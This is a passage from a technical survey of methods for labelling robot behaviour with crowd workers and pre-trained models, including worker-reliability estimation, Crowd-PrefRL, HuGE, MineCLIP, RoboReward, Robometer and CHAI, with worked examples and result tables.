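Suppose workers A, B and C judge whether a sentence fits each of several hundred clips. In a simplified version of the model, worker $i$ is right with probability $a_i$ on every clip, and the workers make mistakes independently. Two workers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

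$$g_{ij} = a_i a_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j)$$

With $c_{ij} = 2g_{ij} - 1$, this becomes

$$c_{ij} = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$$

The three pairs of workers give three equations for three unknowns. For A, the solution is

$$2a_A - 1 = \sqrt{\frac{c_{AB}\,c_{AC}}{c_{BC}}}$$

if we assume that all three do better than guessing. Say A agrees with B on 68% of the clips and with C on 68%, while B and C agree on 58%. Then $c_{AB} = c_{AC} = 0.36$ and $c_{BC} = 0.16$, so $2a_A - 1 = 0.9$ and A is right 95% of the time. The same calculation gives 70% for B and C.

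Now suppose that A says a sentence doesn't fit a clip, and B and C say it does. If half of all the pairs fit, the probability that this one fits is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.7 \times 0.7}{0.05 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.95 \times 0.3 \times 0.3} \approx 0.22$$

The majority says yes, but A is probably right.

The full model gives each worker two rates, one for pairs that fit and one for pairs that don't. It estimates these rates from provisional answers, such as the majority vote, then uses them to revise the answers. It repeats both steps until the rates and answers stabilise.

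Each worker's acceptance rate should be estimated separately for successful and failed attempts, because some workers often accept descriptions of failed ones. Suppose B and C accept "pick up the marker" for 95% of real grasps and 50% of failed ones, while A accepts it for 90% of real grasps and 5% of failed ones. If only A says no, the probability of a real grasp is 28%. If only B says no, it is 77%. Both votes are two to one, but the probabilities differ because a yes from A is much stronger evidence than a yes from B or C.

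The method can fail badly when workers' mistakes aren't independent. If B and C are one person with two accounts, or paste their answers from the same language model, they always agree and $c_{BC}$ is 1. The formula then estimates that B and C are right 100% of the time and A 68%, although A is still right 95% of the time.

Assessing individual workers also requires many answers from each. LEARN's workers described six clips each. In a check of six sentences, a worker who is right 70% of the time would get all six right 12% of the time, and one who is right 90% of the time would make at least one mistake 47% of the time. Spreading clips over many workers limits the influence of each person's habits but makes individual workers hard to assess.

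### Weighting votes in a simulated crowd

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, apply a related method, the Spectral Meta-Learner, to pairwise preferences. Each worker's choice $f_i(x_k)$ for pair $x_k$ is 1 or −1, and the combined choice is

$$\hat y_k = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i \hat v_i\, f_i(x_k)\Big)$$

The weights $\hat v_i$ come from the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix of the workers' choices. Roughly, workers whose choices tend to agree with the others' get more weight. With weights of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the first worker would outvote the other two.

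Chhan and colleagues simulated 300 crowds, 100 each with 7, 11 and 15 members. Most members had error rates between 15% and 40%, similar to the 12% to 37% an earlier study found in people. Weighted votes were more accurate than majority votes in about 90% of the crowds, usually by less than four percentage points. The advantage grew when members differed more in reliability, which makes sense because equally reliable members should have equal weights.

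They then trained simulated walking and running robots on the choices of two 15-member crowds. They selected the first crowd because weighting reduced its errors by about four points, and its weighted votes led to higher rewards than its majority votes on all three tasks. For the second crowd, where the two methods were about equally accurate, the difference in reward was small.

No real people took part. The method requires every worker to judge every pair, so a project that gives each clip to three of several hundred workers would need a version that handles missing answers.

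### Letting the crowd guide exploration

Another approach is to accept that the labels contain mistakes and limit the harm they can do. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023) presents HuGE, short for Human Guided Exploration. People see two images of situations that the agent has reached and pick the one closer to the goal. A model called the goal selector learns from their choices, and the agent then repeats these steps:

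1. It picks a situation that it has reached before and that the goal selector considers promising.
2. It tries to return there and then acts at random for a while.
3. The system relabels the recorded attempt with situations that the agent actually reached, so that it becomes a correct example of how to reach them.
4. The policy trains on the relabelled attempts.

If people choose the wrong image, the agent explores the wrong place, but what it learns about getting there is still correct. The researchers set the goal itself. Potential-based shaping similarly limits the harm from a bad score.

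According to the MIT EECS article *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots*, 109 non-experts in 13 countries gave feedback for tests with real robot arms, which learned to draw the letter U and to pick up and place objects. Each person took less than two minutes to label 30 images or videos. The crowd's labels led to better performance than the researchers' synthetic labels.

According to the article, the agent will eventually learn the task even if people give wrong answers. This is plausible for occasional mistakes, because the agent keeps exploring. But a crowd that consistently preferred a dead end could delay the agent for a long time.

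HuGE can't replace LOReL's reward model, because LOReL's user specifies the goal only in words. A relatedness model could still guide an agent's exploration while a more reliable test, such as a sensor on the drawer, detects success.

### When disagreement is not an error

If one worker writes that the robot picked up the marker and another writes that it missed, at least one is wrong. Many disagreements are less clear-cut. One person may call a drawer open after an inch, and another only when it is halfway out. If two of three checkers accept "open the drawer" for such a clip, researchers can train the model with a target of 2/3 instead of rounding up to 1, so that its score reflects the share of people who would use the phrase.

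Critiques and preferences can differ because people want different things. Chhan and colleagues simulated 150 people judging a hopping robot. Of these, 110 wanted it to move forward fast and 40 wanted it to jump high. If the robot moves faster in one clip and jumps higher in the other, about 73% choose the faster clip. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a difference in reward of $\ln(110/40) \approx 1.0$. It would give the same result if all 150 people slightly preferred speed and each chose the faster clip about 73% of the time. An agent trained on this reward may ignore height, although more than a quarter of the crowd wanted only high jumps.

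Weighting by reliability can make this worse. In a smaller test with 11 people who wanted speed and 4 who wanted height, the dividing line between the two groups' weights was close to zero. A negative weight reverses a person's vote, so a vote for the higher jump counts for the other clip. Reversing votes is reasonable for someone who has confused the two buttons, but not for someone with a different preference.

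Researchers can also use the same weights to identify the minority. In the crowd of 150, a standard clustering method found two groups without the number of groups being set in advance. When Chhan and colleagues combined the votes within each group separately, the labels were wrong about 1% of the time for the minority and never for the majority. Researchers could then train a reward model for each group.

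The two groups could be told apart only while the robot was still learning. After more training, it moved fast and jumped high in the same attempts, so both groups preferred the same clips and their weights no longer differed. Agreement on a set of clips therefore doesn't prove that people share values. To test whether they do, researchers need to show them clips in which those values conflict.

Checks against expert answers can also hide such differences. If the experts value speed and a worker values a smooth ride, the worker may fail the check despite judging every clip carefully. In Yuan and colleagues' driving tasks, the agents trained on crowd choices drove more cautiously and followed the rules more closely. The researchers consider this behaviour closer to what people want.

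To tell an unreliable worker from one with a minority view, researchers need to know who gave which answer. Chhan and colleagues point out that public preference datasets usually leave this out. Keeping an anonymous identifier with every answer, including rejected ones, takes little effort and lets other researchers combine the labels differently later.

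## Descriptions and rewards from pre-trained models

Checking and voting can improve a crowd's labels, but people still have to watch every clip. Since 2022, researchers have given more of this work to models pre-trained on images, video and text from the internet. These models can describe a recording, write commands that it doesn't fulfil, and score the result. People still choose the tasks and define success, and in some projects they also check the models' output.

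### Speech and captions from the internet

Minecraft players often talk while they play, and many upload the recordings to YouTube. *MineDojo* (2022) presents MineCLIP, a relatedness model trained on such videos and their transcripts, so nobody had to write descriptions for it.

MineCLIP's training uses a contrastive loss. The model receives a batch of $N$ clips with the words that accompany them, and computes a similarity $s_{ij}$ between clip $i$ and text $j$. The loss for clip $i$ is

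$$-\ln \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\kappa}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\kappa}}$$

where $\kappa$ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. A second term does the same for each text, with the clips as the alternatives. Suppose a batch has four clips and $\kappa = 1$. If all the similarities are equal, the loss is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If each clip has a similarity of 2 with its own text and 0 with the others, the loss falls to 0.34. The other texts in the batch serve as negatives, and some will be false negatives, for instance when two players both talk about trees.

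Speech is a less reliable label than a crowd worker's description, because players don't always talk about what is on the screen. A player may announce a plan a minute before carrying it out, or thank a subscriber in the middle of a fight. A large collection would mostly average out random mismatches, but if players often announce actions in advance, a model could learn to link "shear the sheep" with walking towards a sheep. Tung and colleagues' narrators largely avoided this problem by describing each action as they performed it, but those videos had to be recorded specially.

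*MineDojo* reports that MineCLIP worked well as a reward and agreed well with human evaluations, which makes it useful for judging creative tasks.

In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues did without videos of the task altogether. Their method, VLM-RM, uses CLIP without further training. CLIP turns the current image and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" into two lists of numbers, $x_s$ and $y_l$, and in the basic version the reward is their cosine similarity:

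$$R(s) = \frac{x_s \cdot y_l}{\lVert x_s\rVert\,\lVert y_l\rVert}$$

A simulated humanoid learned to kneel and to do the splits this way, with no labelled examples. Poses suit the method because a single image shows whether the humanoid has reached one. Tasks defined by a change, such as opening a drawer, suit it less well. CLIP's trouble with words such as "not" also carries over to the reward.

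### Turning successes into failures

Like PixL2R's videos, large robot datasets contain almost no failures. Open X-Embodiment, for instance, combines about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. A reward model trained only on such data could fit its training data well by giving every video the maximum score.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, create examples of failure from successful episodes by either changing the command or shortening the video. Their reward model receives a whole episode and scores its final state from 1 to 5.

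| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the command |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements missed |
| 4 | Nearly complete, with one minor requirement missed |
| 5 | All requirements satisfied |

Lee and colleagues chose a five-step progress scale after an experiment with three simulated tasks. They trained reward models to predict success or failure, continuous progress, or progress in five steps, and then trained robots with each model. Both progress models worked nearly as well as the simulator's true reward, while the success-or-failure model did clearly worse. The researchers preferred the five-step scale to the continuous one because people can apply it more consistently.

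Changing the command is called counterfactual relabelling, and it has four steps:

1. GPT-5 mini receives one frame per second and describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
2. It plans commands for which the same video would deserve a 1, 2, 3 or 4.
3. Qwen3, a small language model, writes one command for each score.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the commands and scores. If they are inconsistent, the pipeline generates a new set.

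For a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove, the pipeline may generate the description "place pepper in the shelf". This gets partial credit because the robot did move the pepper, while "clean the pot on the stove" gets no credit.

These negatives are harder to reject than sentences from randomly chosen clips. The prompts allow only objects visible in the video and exclude commands that the starting scene already satisfies. For scores of 3 and 4, the command must also concern the same main object as the original. A model therefore can't reject these commands just because an object is missing, a shortcut that PixL2R and LOReL had to prevent in other ways.

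Lee and colleagues shorten a video by cutting it at an early, middle or late point, and they keep the original command. GPT-5 mini checks these scores as well. But a shortened video shows a skilled movement that stops too soon, while in a real failure the gripper may slip off a handle or knock over a cup. Real failures come from RoboArena, a collection of attempts by robot policies that human evaluators had scored for progress. It supplies 7,337 of the 45,072 training examples, or 16%.

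Another 6,232 examples are for validation and 2,831 for testing. Lee and colleagues used different original task descriptions in each of the three sets, so their test, unlike PixL2R's, covers tasks the model was not trained on.

### How closely the scores match human judgements

For each test example, one human annotator watched the video and accepted or rejected the proposed score. Lee and colleagues discarded the rejected examples and used a sample of the rest to compare 22 models. They measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's score and the accepted one. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2.

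The table shows some of the results. Lee and colleagues made RoboReward 4B and 8B by training the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL on their data.

| Model | Error on the whole test | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
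| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

Training on robot data reduced the 8B model's error by about a quarter. The general-purpose models in the comparison all date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may do better. Accuracy varied widely between datasets. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos but 1.39 on videos of two arms handling a towel.

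GPT-5 mini's second place may overstate its ability, because the same model planned the false commands and approved the scores. Annotators also saw its reasons for approving a score, which may have influenced them in doubtful cases. On RoboArena, where the scores originally came from people, GPT-5 mini ranks fifth, slightly behind Qwen3-VL 8B. But it beats the larger GPT-5 there too, so its role in making the test can't fully explain its result.

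The 4B model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450 when it was trained without the artificial failures, and to 1.075 when only the shortened videos were removed. However, all the test failures outside RoboArena come from the pipeline that produced the artificial training failures, which favours a model trained on them. On RoboArena, the artificial failures made almost no difference, with an error of 0.806 with them and 0.797 without. Both versions had trained on other RoboArena attempts, so this result doesn't show how much artificial failures help on a robot with no real failures available.

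### Human and model rewards on a real robot

Lee and colleagues also compared people and models as sources of reward. They trained a real robot arm to move a toy monkey onto a towel and to open a drawer. At the end of each attempt, the reward came from a person, who gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, or from one of two models. The table shows how often the robot succeeded in 20 trials after training.

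| Source of reward | Move the monkey | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Human rewards gave the best results, but their advantage over RoboReward is not statistically significant for either task. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.19 for the monkey, where the difference was larger. RoboReward's advantage over Gemini is more certain for the monkey (p = 0.01) than for the drawer (p = 0.05). These tests account only for chance variation between trials, and another training run might have produced a better or worse policy.

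Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for robotics, gave a score of 5 to an attempt in which the drawer stayed shut and only 2 to one in which it opened. It also gave a 5 when the robot was holding the monkey above the towel. Lee and colleagues then prompted the model to describe the videos. Its description of the failed attempt included the gripper closing around the handle and dragging the box, although the video doesn't clearly show either. The researchers suggest that the model filled in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence.

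A crowd worker who writes "pick up the marker" for a failed grasp makes a similar mistake. But workers may disagree about the same clip, whereas a single model may misjudge every clip of that kind. An agent can exploit a consistent false positive, so the model's average error understates the harm that false positive can do.

### Learning from comparisons between videos

RoboReward's training covers only the final state of an episode. *Robometer* presents a model that scores every frame, with a training loss that combines three signals:

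$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{success}}$$

The progress signal comes mainly from successful recordings. At frame $t$ of a recording with $T$ frames, the target is $t/T$. Like PixL2R's similar target, this doesn't suit failed attempts. The Robometer model therefore learns from unscored failures through comparisons instead. It receives two videos and a command and predicts which video fulfils the command better. A program creates these pairs in three ways:

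- It pairs a success with a failure at the same task, or two attempts with different progress scores.
- It pairs videos of two different tasks and uses the command for one of them. The video of the other task loses the comparison and gets a progress target of 0.
- It plays part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work. The version that runs forwards wins.

The success signal trains the model to recognise when the task is complete, so the robot can end an attempt without a person watching.

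The training set has 1,059,370 trajectories from people and 21 kinds of robot, and it includes all of RoboReward's training examples. A recording with several camera views or descriptions may count several times. About 13% of the trajectories come from sources that mix successes and failures, and nearly three-quarters of those are simulated.

Labelling a million trajectories by hand, at 30 seconds each, would take more than 8,000 hours, so the researchers mostly relied on existing task descriptions and labels. They had to correct for operators who let the recording run on after finishing a task. For each source, they watched ten trajectories, marked when the task was complete and set a common finishing point, which took about two minutes.

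They tested the model on new recordings from three universities, using Kendall's $\tau$ to compare its ranking of failed, partly successful and successful attempts with the correct one. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one −1, and random rankings would average about 0.

| Model | Training data | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 4B | RoboReward's | 0.50 |
| RoboReward 8B | RoboReward's | 0.47 |
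| Robometer | RoboReward's | 0.55 |
| Robometer | All 1 million trajectories | 0.64 |

About a third of the gain over RoboReward 4B therefore seems to come from the new training method and the rest from the additional data. RoboReward may also be at a disadvantage because its five-step scores often tie, and ties earn no credit in this measure. On RoboReward's own benchmark, a Robometer model trained on the same data had an error of 0.75. This was better than RoboReward 4B, which builds on the same base model, but worse than RoboReward 8B.

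Comparisons helped even without recorded failures. Training the model on progress alone gave a $\tau$ of 0.31. Adding comparisons made from successful recordings raised it to 0.54, and adding failures raised it to 0.64. Showing the model both videos at once also mattered, since $\tau$ was only 0.33 with the Bradley-Terry model, which scores each video separately.

In direct comparisons, the model picked the right video 97.6% of the time when the two showed different tasks, but only 82.5% of the time when they showed better and worse attempts. Judging how well a robot has done a task is evidently still harder than recognising the task.

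*Robometer* also reports an experiment in which a real robot arm had to move a bowl from a dish rack to the table. Success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer's rewards and to 55% with those of RoboReward 4B. In a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and did not improve with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object. The high score ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

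The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward because the experiment required scores during each attempt, while RoboReward was trained to judge complete episodes. The researchers also used the 4B version, which had done slightly better in their own tests but worse on RoboReward's benchmark.

### Correcting a draft instead of writing one

In CHAI, the captioning project by Cen and colleagues, annotators first label details that a caption could easily miss, such as camera shake. A model uses these labels to draft a caption, and an annotator writes a critique explaining what is wrong or missing and how to fix it. The model then rewrites the caption, and the annotator revises the critique until the new caption is accurate.

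This division of labour reflects the different mistakes that people and models make. Cen and colleagues found that captions written by people had spelling mistakes, awkward wording and events in the wrong order, while captions written by models were fluent but often included objects or movements that did not exist. In a user study, critiquing drafts took less time than editing them by hand and produced more accurate, better-written captions.

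The project produced about 20,000 sets, each containing a model-written draft caption, a human critique and a corrected caption, covering about 4,000 videos. Cen and colleagues used most of these sets to train Qwen3-VL 8B to write captions, critique them and judge which of two captions fits a video better.

Before this training, the model preferred the corrected caption to the draft only 38.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. The drafts may have contained mistakes that this model tends to make itself. RoboReward 8B builds on the same model, so its training labels have to correct any such weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the corrected caption only 62.0% of the time.

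Cen and colleagues then trained the model with critiques from different sources. The table shows how often the model preferred the corrected caption afterwards. For the last three rows, they used Gemini to damage the human critiques in a controlled way.

| Critiques used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the video | 44.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the video | 62.0% |
| People, before a second quality check | 73.1% |
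| People, after the check | 89.8% |
| People, with an error added | 47.1% |
| People, with a necessary correction removed | 56.6% |
| People, with the mistake named but no fix given | 67.2% |

Human critiques were much better training data than Gemini's, even before the second check. But critiques with added errors or missing corrections were worse than Gemini's, so a careless annotator's critiques could be worse than a model's. CHAI's annotators were trained specialists, so these results don't show that ordinary crowd workers would write better critiques than Gemini.

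The test also somewhat favours human critiques, because its corrected captions come from the same workflow. A model trained on those critiques may learn the project's conventions as well as how to find mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and a newer model might write more useful critiques.

### Mistakes that a second model does not catch

Automatic labels can be unreliable, as in SOAR, one source of training data for *Robometer*. In SOAR, a vision-language model guided the robot, and the tasks and success labels were generated automatically. Some tasks were impossible in the scene, others had already begun in the first frame, and some attempts had the wrong success label. *Robometer* used another model to filter out bad examples, which removed 45% of the trajectories.

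That filter was a version of Qwen3-VL 4B, which is also the base model for Robometer. If the base model has trouble detecting whether a gripper has let go of an object, the filter may keep wrong labels of this kind, and training would reinforce the weakness. RoboReward's pipeline carries a similar risk, because GPT-5 mini both describes the videos and checks the labels based on those descriptions.

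Suppose 20% of the proposed labels are wrong and the checker accepts 95% of the correct ones. If it accepts 20% of the wrong ones, about 5% of the labels that pass are wrong. If it has the same weakness as the model that proposed them and accepts 80% of the wrong ones, the share is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 17\%$$

Running the same pipeline on more videos would not lower the share of accepted labels that are wrong. A checker from a different model family might catch more of the mistakes. People can also estimate the error rate by checking a small sample, preferably without seeing the model's reasons. If 34 of 200 accepted labels were wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 12% to 23%. At 30 seconds each, 200 checks would take less than two hours, while checking all of RoboReward's training examples would take about 375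 hours.

### What the user still has to supply

A model that judges success perfectly may still reward behaviour that the user dislikes. RoboReward's scale covers only the final state, so it ignores speed and force. Robometer's training includes whole videos, but its progress targets are the same for a careful success and a rough one. Robometer also acknowledges that its model has no direct information about contact forces and has not been trained to recognise dangerous states.

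Even judging the final state involves choices that matter to users. RoboReward's instructions to GPT-5 mini give releasing an object from the gripper as an example of a minor requirement. A robot that puts a glass on the table but doesn't let go could therefore score 4. That may be reasonable for a general measure of progress, but someone waiting to pick up the glass would probably call it a failure.

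Users can state some of their preferences in the instruction. When *Robometer* tested a coffee-making task with a short instruction, the predicted progress stalled or sometimes fell during successful steps, but it rose steadily with a detailed one. However, users may not think of every condition in advance, and some preferences become clear only when they see the robot at work.

RLHTF and Freeform Preference Learning use pre-trained models but leave such judgements to people. A project with little money for annotation could use automatic labels to train its reward model to distinguish success from failure, and ask people to compare successful attempts that differ in speed, care or side effects.
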